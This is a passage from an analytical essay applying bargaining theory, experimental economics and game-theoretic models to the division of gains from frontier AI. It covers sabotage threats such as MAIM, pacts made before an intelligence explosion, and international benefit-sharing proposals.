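Shared ownership requires less policing. Suppose sabotage would gain an outsider 15 but cut the joint project's earnings by 80, from 120 to 40. An outsider that owned more than 18.75% of the project would lose more than it gained. The threat value gives it about 40%, which is more than enough. The division that treats the outsider as idle may seem fairer, but it gives the outsider only 10, or about 8%, so it would need more outside enforcement. Even a large stake deters sabotage only if the outsider cannot sell it or bet against the project.

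### Making a failed bargain less harmful

Threats do the most damage when both sides commit to incompatible demands. Suppose the laboratory and the outsider in variant A expect this to happen 30% of the time, leaving the laboratory with 40 and the outsider with −10. The rest of the time, the laboratory gives in and gets 85, while the outsider gets 35. On average, the laboratory gets 71.5 and the outsider gets 21.5.

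They could agree in advance that if their demands clash, the outsider will briefly delay the project instead of sabotaging it, leaving them with 90 and −2. Their averages would rise to 86.5 and 23.9. Both would gain whether they expected to clash 5% or 90% of the time.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced this kind of change in 2022 and called it a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this is true no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained.

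The laboratory must keep giving in as often as it would if it faced real sabotage. If it started refusing every demand because a delay is less harmful, the outsider would get −2 every time and would not have accepted the change.

The Center on Long-Term Risk studies ways for AI systems to make such changes. In one, a party adopts a new "surrogate" goal and responds to threats against that goal just as it would to threats against what it originally cared about. If threats against the surrogate goal are also easier to carry out, the other side has a reason to use them instead, and any threat it carries out does less harm.

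Another method is to renegotiate only after demands clash. In the Center's example, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor, and one demands 50% while the other demands 80%. Without renegotiation, one of them would set off a doomsday device. Renegotiation leaves their demands unchanged but replaces that outcome with a struggle for control in which neither uses such a device.

The main risk is that making conflict less harmful encourages larger demands, much as insurance can encourage people to take risks. The other side should therefore take part only if doing so will not raise the demands it faces. The Center says it is still unclear how to define this condition precisely. The parties may also disagree about which improvement to use.

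Safe Pareto improvements do not solve the investment problem either. The outsider in the example still gets 35 whenever the laboratory gives in, and it loses less when the laboratory refuses. Its average payoff rises by 2.4, so its weapon becomes slightly more valuable.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will be strong

Parties can also try to settle before they know who will be able to threaten whom. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers doing this before an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress in AI. In its main example, the United States and China each think they have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of almost all future resources. The winner would get 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1.

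Forethought assumes that each tenfold increase in resources is equally valuable to a country. A 50/50 gamble between 10,000 units and 1 is then worth only as much as a guaranteed 100, so both countries would much rather take 5,000 each. The gains from a deal shrink as the winner becomes easier to predict.

| Chance that the leading country wins | Least it would accept | Least the other would accept | Left to divide |
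|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

News could move the odds in either direction, but a move away from even odds reduces the gains by more than an equal move toward them would add, so waiting makes a deal less valuable on average. Both countries would accept an equal split as long as the leader's chance of winning was below about 92%.

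The argument depends heavily on how much the countries dislike risk. A country that valued every unit equally would see an even gamble as worth about 5,000 units, so it would gain almost nothing from an equal split.

An early agreement also creates the problem that Fearon described. Whichever country would have won must later give up about half of what it could take. Forethought suggests several ways to enforce this:

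- The countries could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations. This requires each to see what the other is doing, and it fails if one country can secretly build a decisive lead.
- They could agree on only the next 20 years or so and then renegotiate. However, both might race to strengthen their positions before the new talks.
- They could give AI systems the power to punish violations, including violations by the country that built them. Each side would need to verify how the other's systems work.
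- They could jointly build an enforcer, or develop advanced AI together so that neither could easily act alone.

Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not.

Private parties could make early deals too. Someone who fears missing out on future wealth could buy insurance from someone more willing to take risks. A third party can hold money the two already have, but not their future income, and courts may not enforce promises to hand over that income.

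People may also sign away resources before they understand their value. In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth, and most sold them almost immediately for very little. To limit such mistakes, Forethought suggests testing whether people understand a deal, cancelling deals that were clearly unwise when made, and capping how much anyone can commit, perhaps at 10% of their future claims.

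## What people do in experiments when one side can destroy value

The rules in the earlier sections rest on assumptions about how people bargain, such as that people respond fully to what each side would get without a deal, or that they never carry out a threat that would leave them worse off. Economists test these assumptions by paying volunteers, usually students, to bargain under controlled conditions and comparing the resulting deals with the predictions.

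### Responding to a stronger fallback

Suppose two people can share £10 if they agree on how to divide it, and each gets a smaller known sum, their fallback, if they don't. If they split the gain from agreement equally, a person whose fallback rises by £1 should end up with 50p more. If the other person's fallback rises by £1 instead, the first person should end up with 50p less. The sizes of these two effects add up to a combined response of 1.

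The four positions disagree mainly about what happens when there is no deal. When the fallbacks are fixed sums and each side can make its own demand, the threat value, the equilibrium fallback and the ROSE value all predict a response of 1. An experiment with these conditions therefore tests a step in the reasoning that these three share.

People respond less than this. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, drew the two fallbacks at random, between 5% and 45% of the total. In one version, both people made a single demand simultaneously and got only their fallbacks if the demands exceeded the total. In the other, they could exchange offers freely. The combined response was about 0.4 in the first version and 0.6 in the second. Practice and moderate changes in the stakes made little difference.

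In a follow-up study, *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), 176 people at the University of Aberdeen earned their fallbacks before bargaining over £10. Each spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers, for 15p a string. One person in each pair had shorter strings, so in about a quarter of the pairs one person's fallback was above £5, and an equal split would have left that person worse off than no deal. The table shows the combined response.

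| | One simultaneous demand each | Free exchange of offers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fallback is above half the total | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| One fallback is above half the total | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Only the 0.82 is statistically compatible with a full response. Equal splits explain much of the pattern. When neither fallback was above half, they made up 54% of agreements in the simultaneous version and 42% in the other. When one fallback was above half, they made up only 5% and 8%. People seem to treat an equal split as the normal deal unless it would give one of them less than their fallback.

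If the outsider is idle after a refusal, the laboratory's fallback of 100 is far above half of 120, so we should expect a split close to the predicted 110 and 10. In variant B, sabotage lowers the fallbacks to 40 and 15, and a split of 60 each becomes acceptable to both. With a response of 0.67, the laboratory's lead of 25 in fallback payoffs would become a lead of about 17 in the deal. The outsider would get about 52, more than the 47.5 it gets under the threat value and the equilibrium fallback. Sabotage would therefore help the outsider both by weakening the laboratory's fallback and by making an equal split harder for the laboratory to reject.

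Risk aversion doesn't explain the weak response. Anbarci and Feltovich show that the standard models of risk aversion predict a combined response of at least 1. A simple model in which people also care about the other person's payoff fits their main results better.

Social pressure can weaken the response further. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer in which people bargained face to face and signed a joint record of the deal. Many split the money equally, even when one of them could have had about 80% of it by refusing. In a second experiment in 1985, favoured players used their position more if they had won it in a game and the instructions made clear that using it was acceptable, but they still got less on average than their fallback.

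Organizations are probably less drawn to an equal split than students dividing £10 are. A company's shareholders would want to know why its negotiator accepted less than the company could have had alone. The value of a large project is also uncertain, so the two sides may disagree about what half of it is worth.

In *Two-Person Bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen tested the assumptions behind Nash's 1950 solution with 30 pairs. People treated symmetric positions equally and ignored irrelevant alternatives, as Nash assumed. But changing the scale of the payoffs affected the deals, which Nash's theory rules out. Nydegger and Owen suggest that people compare their payoff with the other person's whenever they can. The threat value depends on such comparisons because it is based on the gap between payoffs.

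### A threat that also hurts its maker

The outsider in variant A can do great damage, but only if it also takes a loss. Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024) tested this kind of threat in *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*. Two players, A and B, bargained over 100 tokens by exchanging offers in real time, with no other communication. If they failed to agree, each got a fallback payoff that both knew in advance.

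In some sessions, if negotiation failed, B could choose a "nuclear" outcome that devastated A's payoff and badly hurt B's own. In others, B first had to activate this option, and A could see the activation, so B could use it as a warning. Each pair met only once, so B had nothing to gain by carrying out the threat.

The rules make different predictions:

- Under the equilibrium fallback, the option should change nothing, because a self-interested B would never use it.
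- The same is true under the ROSE value, unless B can commit itself to using the option if A refuses to pay.
- Under the threat value, the option should move money from A to B if it would hurt A more than B.

The results matched none of these. A earned considerably less than in sessions without the option, but B did not earn significantly more overall, so their combined payoff fell.

Part of the loss came from agreements in rounds where the two fallbacks added up to more than 100, so the players would have earned more in total by not agreeing. Suppose both fallbacks are 60. Without the nuclear option, A would refuse anything below 60. If A fears the option, it might accept 35, leaving B with 65. B then gets 5 more than its fallback and A gets 25 less. The option led to more agreements mainly in rounds where agreeing brought no joint gain, and did not increase the number of agreements that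 raised the total.

The rest of the loss came from players who carried out the threat. The harm was greater when B had to activate the option first. Activation helped B only when A was bargaining especially hard, because it made A more willing to compromise.

These results weaken the third position's claim that a threat has no effect if a self-interested person would not carry it out. They also weaken the case for using the threat value to measure what the person making the threat can expect to gain. A laboratory that faces such a threat may lose money even though the outsider doesn't profit.

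The experiment does not fully test Nash's model, because B could activate the option but could not bind itself to use it. A government that passes a law requiring retaliation is more firmly committed than B was. It may also carry out a threat in order to protect its reputation, which B had no reason to do in a single anonymous meeting.

In the two-person experiment reported in *The Face of Bargaining*, people found it hardest to agree when both could threaten each other, and somewhat easier when only one could. They earned the most possible only when neither could.

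Threats can also raise joint earnings. In another experiment, two players acted as rival firms that could gain by cooperating but were tempted to cheat. Pairs that could send threatening messages earned more than pairs that could send only promises or no messages. People may be more likely to keep a bargain if cheating will be punished, while threats to punish refusal mainly affect how the gains are divided.

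### Who destroys value at a loss?

Like the players who used the nuclear option, many people are willing to pay to hurt someone. Bosman and van Winden (2000), in *The Behavioral Impact of Emotions in a Power-to-Take Game*, studied this willingness among 78 people, nearly all students at the University of Amsterdam. Each first spent half an hour on a computer task that paid up to 15 guilders, or about $7.50. The experimenters then paired them at random. One member of each pair, the taker, chose what percentage of the other's earnings to take. The other, the responder, could destroy any part of their own earnings before the transfer.

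If the taker demanded 70%, destroying a guilder cost the responder 0.3 guilders and the taker 0.7. The table groups the 39 pairs by the percentage demanded.

| Percentage demanded | Pairs | Responders who destroyed money | Average percentage the taker received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 13 | 0 | 30 |
| 60 to 67 | 7 | 0 | 65 |
| 70 | 11 | 3 | 55 |
| 75 to 100 | 8 | 5 | 31 |

Nobody destroyed anything when the demand was below 70%, and takers who asked for slightly less than that did best. With so few pairs, the exact threshold could be a coincidence, but takers who demanded most of the money clearly ran a risk.

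A purely self-interested responder would accept any demand below 100%, so a taker who expected this would demand 99%. The game also resembles Kurz and Aumann's tax model, in which a majority can seize a minority's income and the minority can destroy it. That model predicts a demand of 50% and no destruction. The average demand was 58.5%, much closer to 50% than to 99%. But the most common demand was 70%, and eight responders destroyed money, so Bosman and van Winden conclude that neither model describes the data well.

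Of those eight, seven destroyed everything or almost everything. Responders who reported more irritation or contempt were more likely to destroy money, while reported anger and envy had no significant effect. Among the 22 responders who said what demand they had expected, only those who had expected a lower one destroyed money. According to the estimates, destruction became more likely than not when the demand was over 20 percentage points higher than expected. An outsider who has been led to expect a large share may therefore react badly to an offer they would otherwise have accepted.

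Responders also lost less by destroying value when demands were higher, so this experiment cannot fully separate the effect of anger from the effect of having less to lose. Ultimatum game experiments show that intentions matter in their own right. As Bosman and van Winden report, Blount found in 1995 that people rejected low offers more often when the other player had chosen them than when a computer had picked them at random. In a 2003 experiment that Anbarci and Feltovich describe, Falk and colleagues limited proposers to two possible demands. Responders rejected a demand for 80% much more often if the proposer could have asked for half than if the only alternative was to demand everything.

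The joy-of-destruction game, which Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh introduced in 2009, removes the unfair demand. Each of two players can destroy some of the other's money but gains nothing by doing so. A purely self-interested player has no reason to destroy anything, so any destruction points to another motive, such as spite.

Dislike of being behind can make an apparently empty threat credible. Suppose the outsider in variant A feels each unit of the laboratory's lead as a loss of α units, as in a model of fairness that Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999. After a refusal, its options are worth

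staying idle: 0 − 100α

sabotage: −10 − 50α

The outsider prefers sabotage if α is above 0.2. Splitting the monetary gain equally then gives the same division as the threat value, 85 and 35. The third position can therefore account for spite and resentment, but only if we know how strong they are. If we counted only money, the outsider would look harmless.

It is uncertain how far this applies to organizations. Bosman and van Winden note that emotions usually pass quickly, and a company's board or a government may take months to decide whether to retaliate. When several people must act together, each may want to punish only if the others do. The sums in these experiments were also small, and someone who gives up a few dollars to punish an insult might not give up a year's revenue. But an official who orders sabotage may not bear the losses personally, so the organization's losses may do little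 to deter them.

### Do people share money by the Shapley value?

In the experiments described so far, participants had their own money at stake. To find out what people consider fair, de Clippel and Rozen (2020, *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*) asked 286 people at Brown University to divide money among three others. The deciders received a fixed payment whatever they chose.

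They saw how much each pair and the whole group of three could earn. Nobody could earn anything alone. In one treatment, the three recipients had won their positions by answering quiz questions, and in another, they got their positions at random. In both, the recipients were paid according to one randomly chosen decision. In a third treatment, the recipients were fictional musicians who could perform as a duo or a trio, and the amounts were ten times as large.

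In one of the seven problems, two recipients could earn $60 together and the third added nothing. The table shows the average division, with the musicians' amounts divided by ten.

| | First recipient | Second recipient | Third recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Quiz | 24.30 | 24.36 | 11.34 |
| Random positions | 22.94 | 24.06 | 13.00 |
| Musicians | 24.85 | 25.61 | 9.54 |

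The deciders gave the third recipient a share, clearly rejecting the null player axiom. But their average choices satisfied symmetry and mostly satisfied additivity, which critics doubt as a norm.

A mixture of the Shapley value and an equal split described the averages well. The weight on the Shapley value was 0.37 in the quiz and random treatments and 0.61 for the musicians. If people divided the three towns' saving of 20 in the same way, E would get 7.9 with a weight of 0.37 or 8.7 with a weight of 0.61, instead of its Shapley value of 10. W and S would each get 6.1 or 5.6 instead of 5.

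These results support the first position's basic idea that shares should depend on what people add, but they also show that many people want everyone in the group to get something. The weights changed considerably with the setting, so these figures are not reliable estimates of how a court or a treaty conference would divide a surplus.

The deciders also never faced a case like the one in the laboratory, where one party can earn 100 alone. Two later online experiments, with about 75 people each, used the same method but let individuals earn money by themselves. People then gave much more weight to those individual earnings. Their divisions bore little relation to the Shapley value and violated additivity as well as the null player axiom.

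People who bargain for themselves may divide money differently than impartial observers do. De Clippel and Rozen describe a 2012 experiment by Nash, Nagel, Ockenfels and Selten in which three players bargained 40 times. Each time, the procedure selected one player to divide the total, who always either split it equally or took the largest share. When one player made aggressive demands, the others did too. The average divisions therefore reflected retaliation and reputation as well as what each player could contribute.

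A strong fallback can even be a disadvantage when a deal does not need everyone's consent. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017) studied this in theory and in experiments in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*. In their model, each player receives a known sum if the talks break down. A player with a larger sum can expect a larger share under unanimity, but possibly a smaller one under majority rule. According to a University of Nottingham summary, the others must offer such a player more to join the agreement, so they are likely to form a majority without it.

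In this and the other three-person experiments, outsiders could not change a coalition's earnings by regrouping, so the experiments do not test the assumptions about alliances in the extensions of the Shapley value. Once a majority has agreed to leave out an expensive partner, it also faces no threat from that partner, whereas the laboratory in variant B does face a threat because an outsider left out of the project would profit from sabotage.

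## Governments outside a frontier AI project: sabotage, licences and offers to share benefits

Governments are among the most powerful real examples of the outsider. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, comes mainly from companies in the United States and China. A government with no stake in such a project could respond to it in several ways:

- It could sabotage the project.
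- It could refuse to sell something the project needs. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, for example, and Japan and the Netherlands help to enforce the restrictions.
- It could refuse a licence, if the developer needs its permission to release a model.
- It could start a rival project, which might overtake the first one or cause accidents that hurt both countries.

A country could cut a project's earnings from 100 to 40 by refusing to sell it chips, building a better model or wrecking its machines, so a formula that uses only payoffs treats the three alike. A moral baseline may treat them differently, because refusing to sell chips is usually withholding help and building a better model is competing, while wrecking machines is destroying property.

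### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect governments to use the threat of sabotage to stop each other from racing ahead to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state tried to dominate the others by building it, rivals would disable the project, by means ranging from covert interference to physical attack. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could start a nuclear war and survive it.

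MAIM can be read as a claim about the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. A government that expects to earn 100 by going ahead alone has little reason to share. If its rivals would disable the project, going ahead alone is worth much less, so the government has more to gain from an agreement.

MAIM also depends on what the outsider would get by doing nothing. In variant A, the outsider lost nothing by staying idle, so it had no reason to give up 10 to carry out sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states' survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. A government that believes this may prefer sabotage to waiting, despite the loss.

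We add this fear to variant A. Suppose the laboratory belongs to one country and the outsider is another country's government. The payoffs are the same as before, except that the outsider suffers a further loss if the project succeeds without it. A joint project or a sabotaged one causes no such loss. We still assume transferable utility, although that assumption is doubtful here.

The table shows the outsider's share of the 120. The ROSE column assumes that the laboratory's country can only pay and that the outsider is free to join.

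| Outsider's loss if the project succeeds without it | Outsider assumed idle | Threat value | Equilibrium fallback | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 35 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 35 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| 30 | −5 | 35 | 35 | 0 |

If the outsider can only wait, its fear of loss weakens its bargaining position. Facing a loss of 30, it would pay the laboratory 5 to be included. But a loss above 10 also makes its threat of sabotage credible. The equilibrium fallback then gives the outsider 35, so the two countries' shares depend mostly on whether the outsider would actually carry out the sabotage.

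### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, doubt the MAIM proposal. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assessed it soon after it appeared. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates their objections and proposes an alternative.

One objection is that sabotage would probably fail. The United States and China each have hundreds of relevant sites, and Mazarr thinks neither country could hit all of the other's without nuclear weapons. Another is that a government would have no obvious threshold for when to act, and its intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. A country that reached superintelligence quickly might also be able to block an attack.

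These objections affect the division in different ways. The next table assumes that the outsider would lose 30 if left out. If sabotage fails, the outsider bears that loss as well as the cost of trying.

| Sabotage | Outsider's share, threat value | Outsider's share, equilibrium fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Always works and costs 10 | 35 | 35 |
| Works half the time and costs 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Works 30% of the time and costs 10 | 3.5 | −5 |
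| Always works and costs 50 | 15 | −5 |

Unreliable sabotage is worth less under both rules. The rules diverge when the outsider would rather accept being left out than attempt sabotage. In the last row, for example, retaliation might raise the cost of sabotage to 50, more than the 30 at stake. The threat value still gives the outsider 15 because the laboratory would lose 60, but under the equilibrium fallback the outsider has to pay to join.

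*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better surveillance and security may in time make covert sabotage infeasible. It concludes that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would then rest entirely on the threat of military strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

MAIM is also less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. During the Cold War, each side had weapons that would survive a first strike, so striking first was pointless. Mazarr points out that MAIM instead requires each side to be ready to strike first. He fears that two governments watching each other for an ill-defined moment of danger would misread what they saw.

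*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to contrast an AI race with a nuclear standoff. In a nuclear standoff, each side has more reason to wait when war would be more destructive. In the model's AI race, a worse catastrophe gives neither side more reason to wait, because one side's waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely and the winner dominates the loser so completely that the loser cannot retaliate. If this is right, a deterrent has to work before the leader succeeds, when the evidence is least clear.

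The outsider's loss from waiting is also uncertain. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, argues that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the mental work people do, would not automatically make a country dominant. The country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power. Mazarr likewise expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, and sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment would give one side total control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the effects on international relations as very hard to predict. Two governments could therefore sincerely disagree about whether the outsider's loss is 5 or 30, and so about whether its threat is credible.

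Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they make those projects and the rest of society harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning or slowing the race. The promise resembles removing sabotage as an option in the game. Resilience makes the promise easier to believe, because a country would gain less by breaking it. But resilience would also weaken an outsider whose only leverage is the threat of sabotage, so the outsider might want something in exchange.

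### Models in which sabotage pays

Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches a less reassuring result. It models the United States and China as two players, first in a single prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, although both would do better if they both cooperated. Economic growth is highest if both countries cooperate, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

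The middle column below shows invented payoffs with this structure. The last column subtracts 1.5 from each country's payoff unless both cooperate, to represent a danger that threatens them equally.

| What happens | Payoff to one country | Payoff with a shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| It sabotages and the other cooperates | 4 | 2.5 |
| It cooperates and the other sabotages | 0 | −1.5 |
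| Both sabotage | 1 | −0.5 |

In the middle column, a country gains 1 from sabotage whatever the other does. Root then adds powerful new weapons made possible by AGI, repeated dealings between the countries, and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes competition fiercer. The result for repeated dealings is somewhat surprising, because they often help players cooperate. Root finds more hope in the growing risks of misuse, proliferation and AI that does not do what its developers intended, which could create conditions for cooperation on limiting the technology's spread.

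The last column shows how a shared risk can do this. Each country now prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, but still prefers sabotage if it expects sabotage. Any shared cost above 1 has this effect. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this kind. They reason that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as advocates of racing usually argue, then racing is also extremely dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states choosing between racing and pausing, and calculates how high the costs must be for a moratorium to benefit both.

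In a prisoner's dilemma, a country gains by cheating even if it trusts the other to comply, so an agreement needs penalties or payments. In a trust dilemma, inspections that show each country what the other is doing may be enough. An equilibrium fallback is also harder to define in a trust dilemma, because mutual cooperation and mutual sabotage are both equilibria.

Root and Mazarr disagree about the payoffs. Root's first model resembles variant B, where sabotage leaves the saboteur better off. Mazarr thinks real governments are closer to variant A, because an attack would risk a war for a doubtful gain. Game theory can show what follows from either view, but choosing between them requires evidence about military capabilities and political aims.

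### Sharing discoveries to keep a rival out

A rival project can be a more believable threat than sabotage, because a government may want to build one anyway. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies whether a leading state could prevent rival projects by sharing some of its discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not using it to make weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons receive this help in return for not seeking such weapons.

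In the model, two states, a leader and a laggard, decide in each period whether to spend 1 on research. Discoveries come at random, and any new one may be a transformative AI that ends the race. Research also sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. Each ordinary discovery produces a fixed benefit in every period. The leader keeps the whole benefit if only it has the discovery, and the two states split it equally if both have it.

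The leader and the laggard can avoid a race by agreeing that the laggard will stop its research and the leader will hand over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. This keeps the gap between them the same. If either breaks the pact, they go back to acting without an agreement, which can mean racing until one of them wins.

Suppose each discovery is worth 0.9 per period, and the leader has 12 discoveries to the laggard's 10. The laggard gets 4.5 per period without paying for research. The leader gets 6.3, minus 1 for research, and can expect to reach transformative AI first. Both also avoid the accidents that the laggard's research would have caused.

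In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the winner of the race gets a payoff of 1 in every later period and the loser gets −4. The pact then works only if the gap is exactly two discoveries. If the gap is one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good enough chance of overtaking. Once the gap reaches three, the leader is safe enough to stop sharing. They call this the Goldilocks effect, and it appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep researching. If they are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind will either drop out or accept a pact.

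It is hard to tell whether the United States and China are in the workable range, because the model measures the gap between them in discoveries, and nobody has worked out how to convert months into discoveries. Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) put the best Chinese model with downloadable weights about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that China is about seven months behind.

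A leader that shares its discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the pact. If it paid cash instead, it would stop once it was too far ahead to catch. Stafford and Trager find that a knowledge-sharing pact can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

The model follows the third position, because the laggard's benefits depend on what both sides would do if the pact collapsed. It tests whether one particular exchange would hold despite each side's incentive to break it, but it doesn't produce a fair division or even a unique one.

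### Offers to share benefits

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider set of offers. A country with frontier developers could share resources for building AI, such as computing power and data, or it could share access to finished systems or part of the financial proceeds. Some supporters of sharing want to help poorer countries grow or develop their own technology. Others want something in return, such as compliance with safety standards, diplomatic support or an end to a rival's risky research.

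Sharing can also reduce the incentive to race by leaving the loser better off. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, illustrates this with a simple model in which two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. One country develops AGI first, and the other still gets a smaller benefit as the technology spreads.

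Suppose, for illustration, that two countries are racing and the winner gets 100 and the loser 20. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, its chance rises to 70%. Accelerating also adds risk, which lowers the payoff of any country that does it by 10. A country that accelerates alone raises its expected payoff from 60 to 66, and if the other is already accelerating, joining in raises its payoff from 44 to 50. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, though they would get 60 each if neither did.

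Now suppose they agree in advance that the winner will give the loser 20, so that they get 80 and 40. Accelerating alone would lower a country's average payoff from 60 to 58, and matching a rival's acceleration would lower it from 52 to 50, so both keep to the normal pace. The promise doesn't lower either country's average payoff, because each is equally likely to win. But both countries have to believe the promise, and a winner with overwhelming power may not keep it.

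*Sharing the AI Windfall* considers what the United States could offer in exchange for restraint. It distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which strengthens the recipient. Giving money or monitored access to an older model is usually benefit-sharing, while giving a vote on how to develop or use the most advanced models is power-sharing.

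In bargaining, sharing power differs from sharing benefits because it changes what the recipient would have if the deal collapsed. China might not give up its most advanced AI development for benefits that the United States could later withdraw. *Sharing the AI Windfall* also notes that China might see an attack on American data centres as in its interest if it feared a decisive American advantage. A payment to prevent such an attack would be a response to a threat, even if the treaty called it benefit-sharing.

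Other proposals use the benefits of membership as an incentive. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests offering access to safe technology to countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) would let countries import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint project that would share its benefits equitably among member states, alongside a global moratorium on other advanced AI development.

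None of these proposals names one of the four positions, but the terms of each exchange suggest which is closest.

| Proposal | Who receives what | In return for what | Closest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sharing the AI Windfall*, offers to allies | Allies receive money, protection or monitored access to models | Supplies for AI development and support for export controls | First, because allies are paid for what they add |
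| *Sharing the AI Windfall*, offers to rivals | Rivals receive defensive AI tools or, in larger deals, some power | An end to high-risk development and to theft of models | Third if the rival would otherwise do these things, second if it is only threatening to |
| Belfield | Certified countries receive advanced chips | Regulation and outside monitoring | First, because suppliers trade access for compliance |
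| *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* | Member states receive an equitable share of the benefits | Support for the joint project and the moratorium | None for the division itself |

How a country sees Belfield's proposal also depends on its baseline. A country that has never had access to advanced chips would see certification as a condition for a new benefit, while one that already buys them freely could see it as a threat to take that access away.

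Accepting benefits can weaken a country. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use the prospect of withdrawing benefits to coerce recipients. Suppose a country can either earn 20 from its own AI industry or use foreign systems that are worth 50 to it and cost the provider nothing to supply. If the country and the provider split the gain of 30 equally, the country pays 15 and keeps 35. If it then closes its own industry, its fallback is 0 when the contract comes up for renewal, so an equal split leaves it paying 25 and keeping only 25.

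The country could protect itself by suspending its industry instead of dismantling it. *Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends such reversible steps, along with outside inspections and forfeitable deposits. It concedes that these may fail if one country becomes powerful enough to ignore any penalty.

### Claims based on need or equality

Many people who would benefit from AI have nothing to trade and no way to threaten anyone. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that these people still have a claim, because everyone is morally entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they contributed to it.

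One example is the obstetric forceps, which the Chamberlen family of London invented in the early 1600s and kept secret for more than three generations. The women who died for lack of forceps had added nothing to the invention and could not have harmed its owners, so a rule that rewards only contributions or threats would give them nothing. By contrast, Volvo let other manufacturers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties, and the design spread quickly around the world.

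Gabriel and Kasirzadeh draw on human rights, beneficence, the luck of where people are born, injustice in the world economy, and the shared knowledge that inventions build on. The argument from shared knowledge is closest to the first position, since many people helped create that knowledge. The argument from human rights depends on need, so it weakens as people's basic needs are met. The two arguments could support very different payments to a rich country whose scientists contributed a lot and a poor country whose scientists contributed little.

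This reasoning follows none of the four positions, although de Clippel and Rozen's participants also gave something to a recipient who had added nothing.

The Windfall Clause is a proposal to turn such a claim into a commitment. As Dennis and colleagues explain, AI companies would promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, perhaps a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. People around the world could receive the money without giving anything in return. Companies would make the promise before they had such profits, when it would cost them less.

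"Equal" can also mean equal between countries or equal between people. If two countries with 1 million and 99 million people share 100 units, each country gets 50 under the first meaning, while the smaller gets 1 and the larger 99 under the second. Dennis and colleagues leave open whether countries should get equal shares or the division should depend on population or favour the least developed countries.

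These claims are weak in practice mainly because a project can be built without meeting them. Foreign aid is a discouraging precedent, since only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. A poor country may therefore do better if it can attach its claim to a treaty that richer countries need it to sign.

### Treaties to limit AI, and how to leave them

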